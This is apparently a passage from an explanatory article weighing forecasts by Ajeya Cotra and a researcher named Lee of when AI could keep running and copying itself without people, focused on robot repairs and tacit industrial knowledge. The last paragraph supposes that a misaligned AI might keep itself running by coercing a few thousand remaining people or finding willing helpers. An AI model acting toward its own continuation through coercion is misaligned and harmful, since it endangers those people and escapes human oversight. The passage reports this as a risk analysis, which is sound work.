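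In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing group METR, proposed a stricter standard in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would be self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and replace its own robots. Cotra thinks AI might meet this standard within five years and is more likely than not to meet it within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

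Much of their disagreement is about repairs. Lee doubts that a humanoid is useful if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. If each robot broke down once a week and took a technician four hours to fix, the 1,000 robots in the cost model would need about 100 full-time technicians, and a million would need about 100,000. Training on operators' recordings would not change those numbers unless the robots also learned to do the repairs and had a supply of parts.

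The experience of skilled workers is another obstacle. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because much of what the staff know is not written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

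A misaligned AI could become dangerous well before it was self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that the present AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might keep itself running by coercing them or finding enough willing helpers. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world. Remote operators could reduce the number of people needed for tasks that a robot can do under human control, but someone would still have to go to a broken robot unless another robot nearby could repair it.
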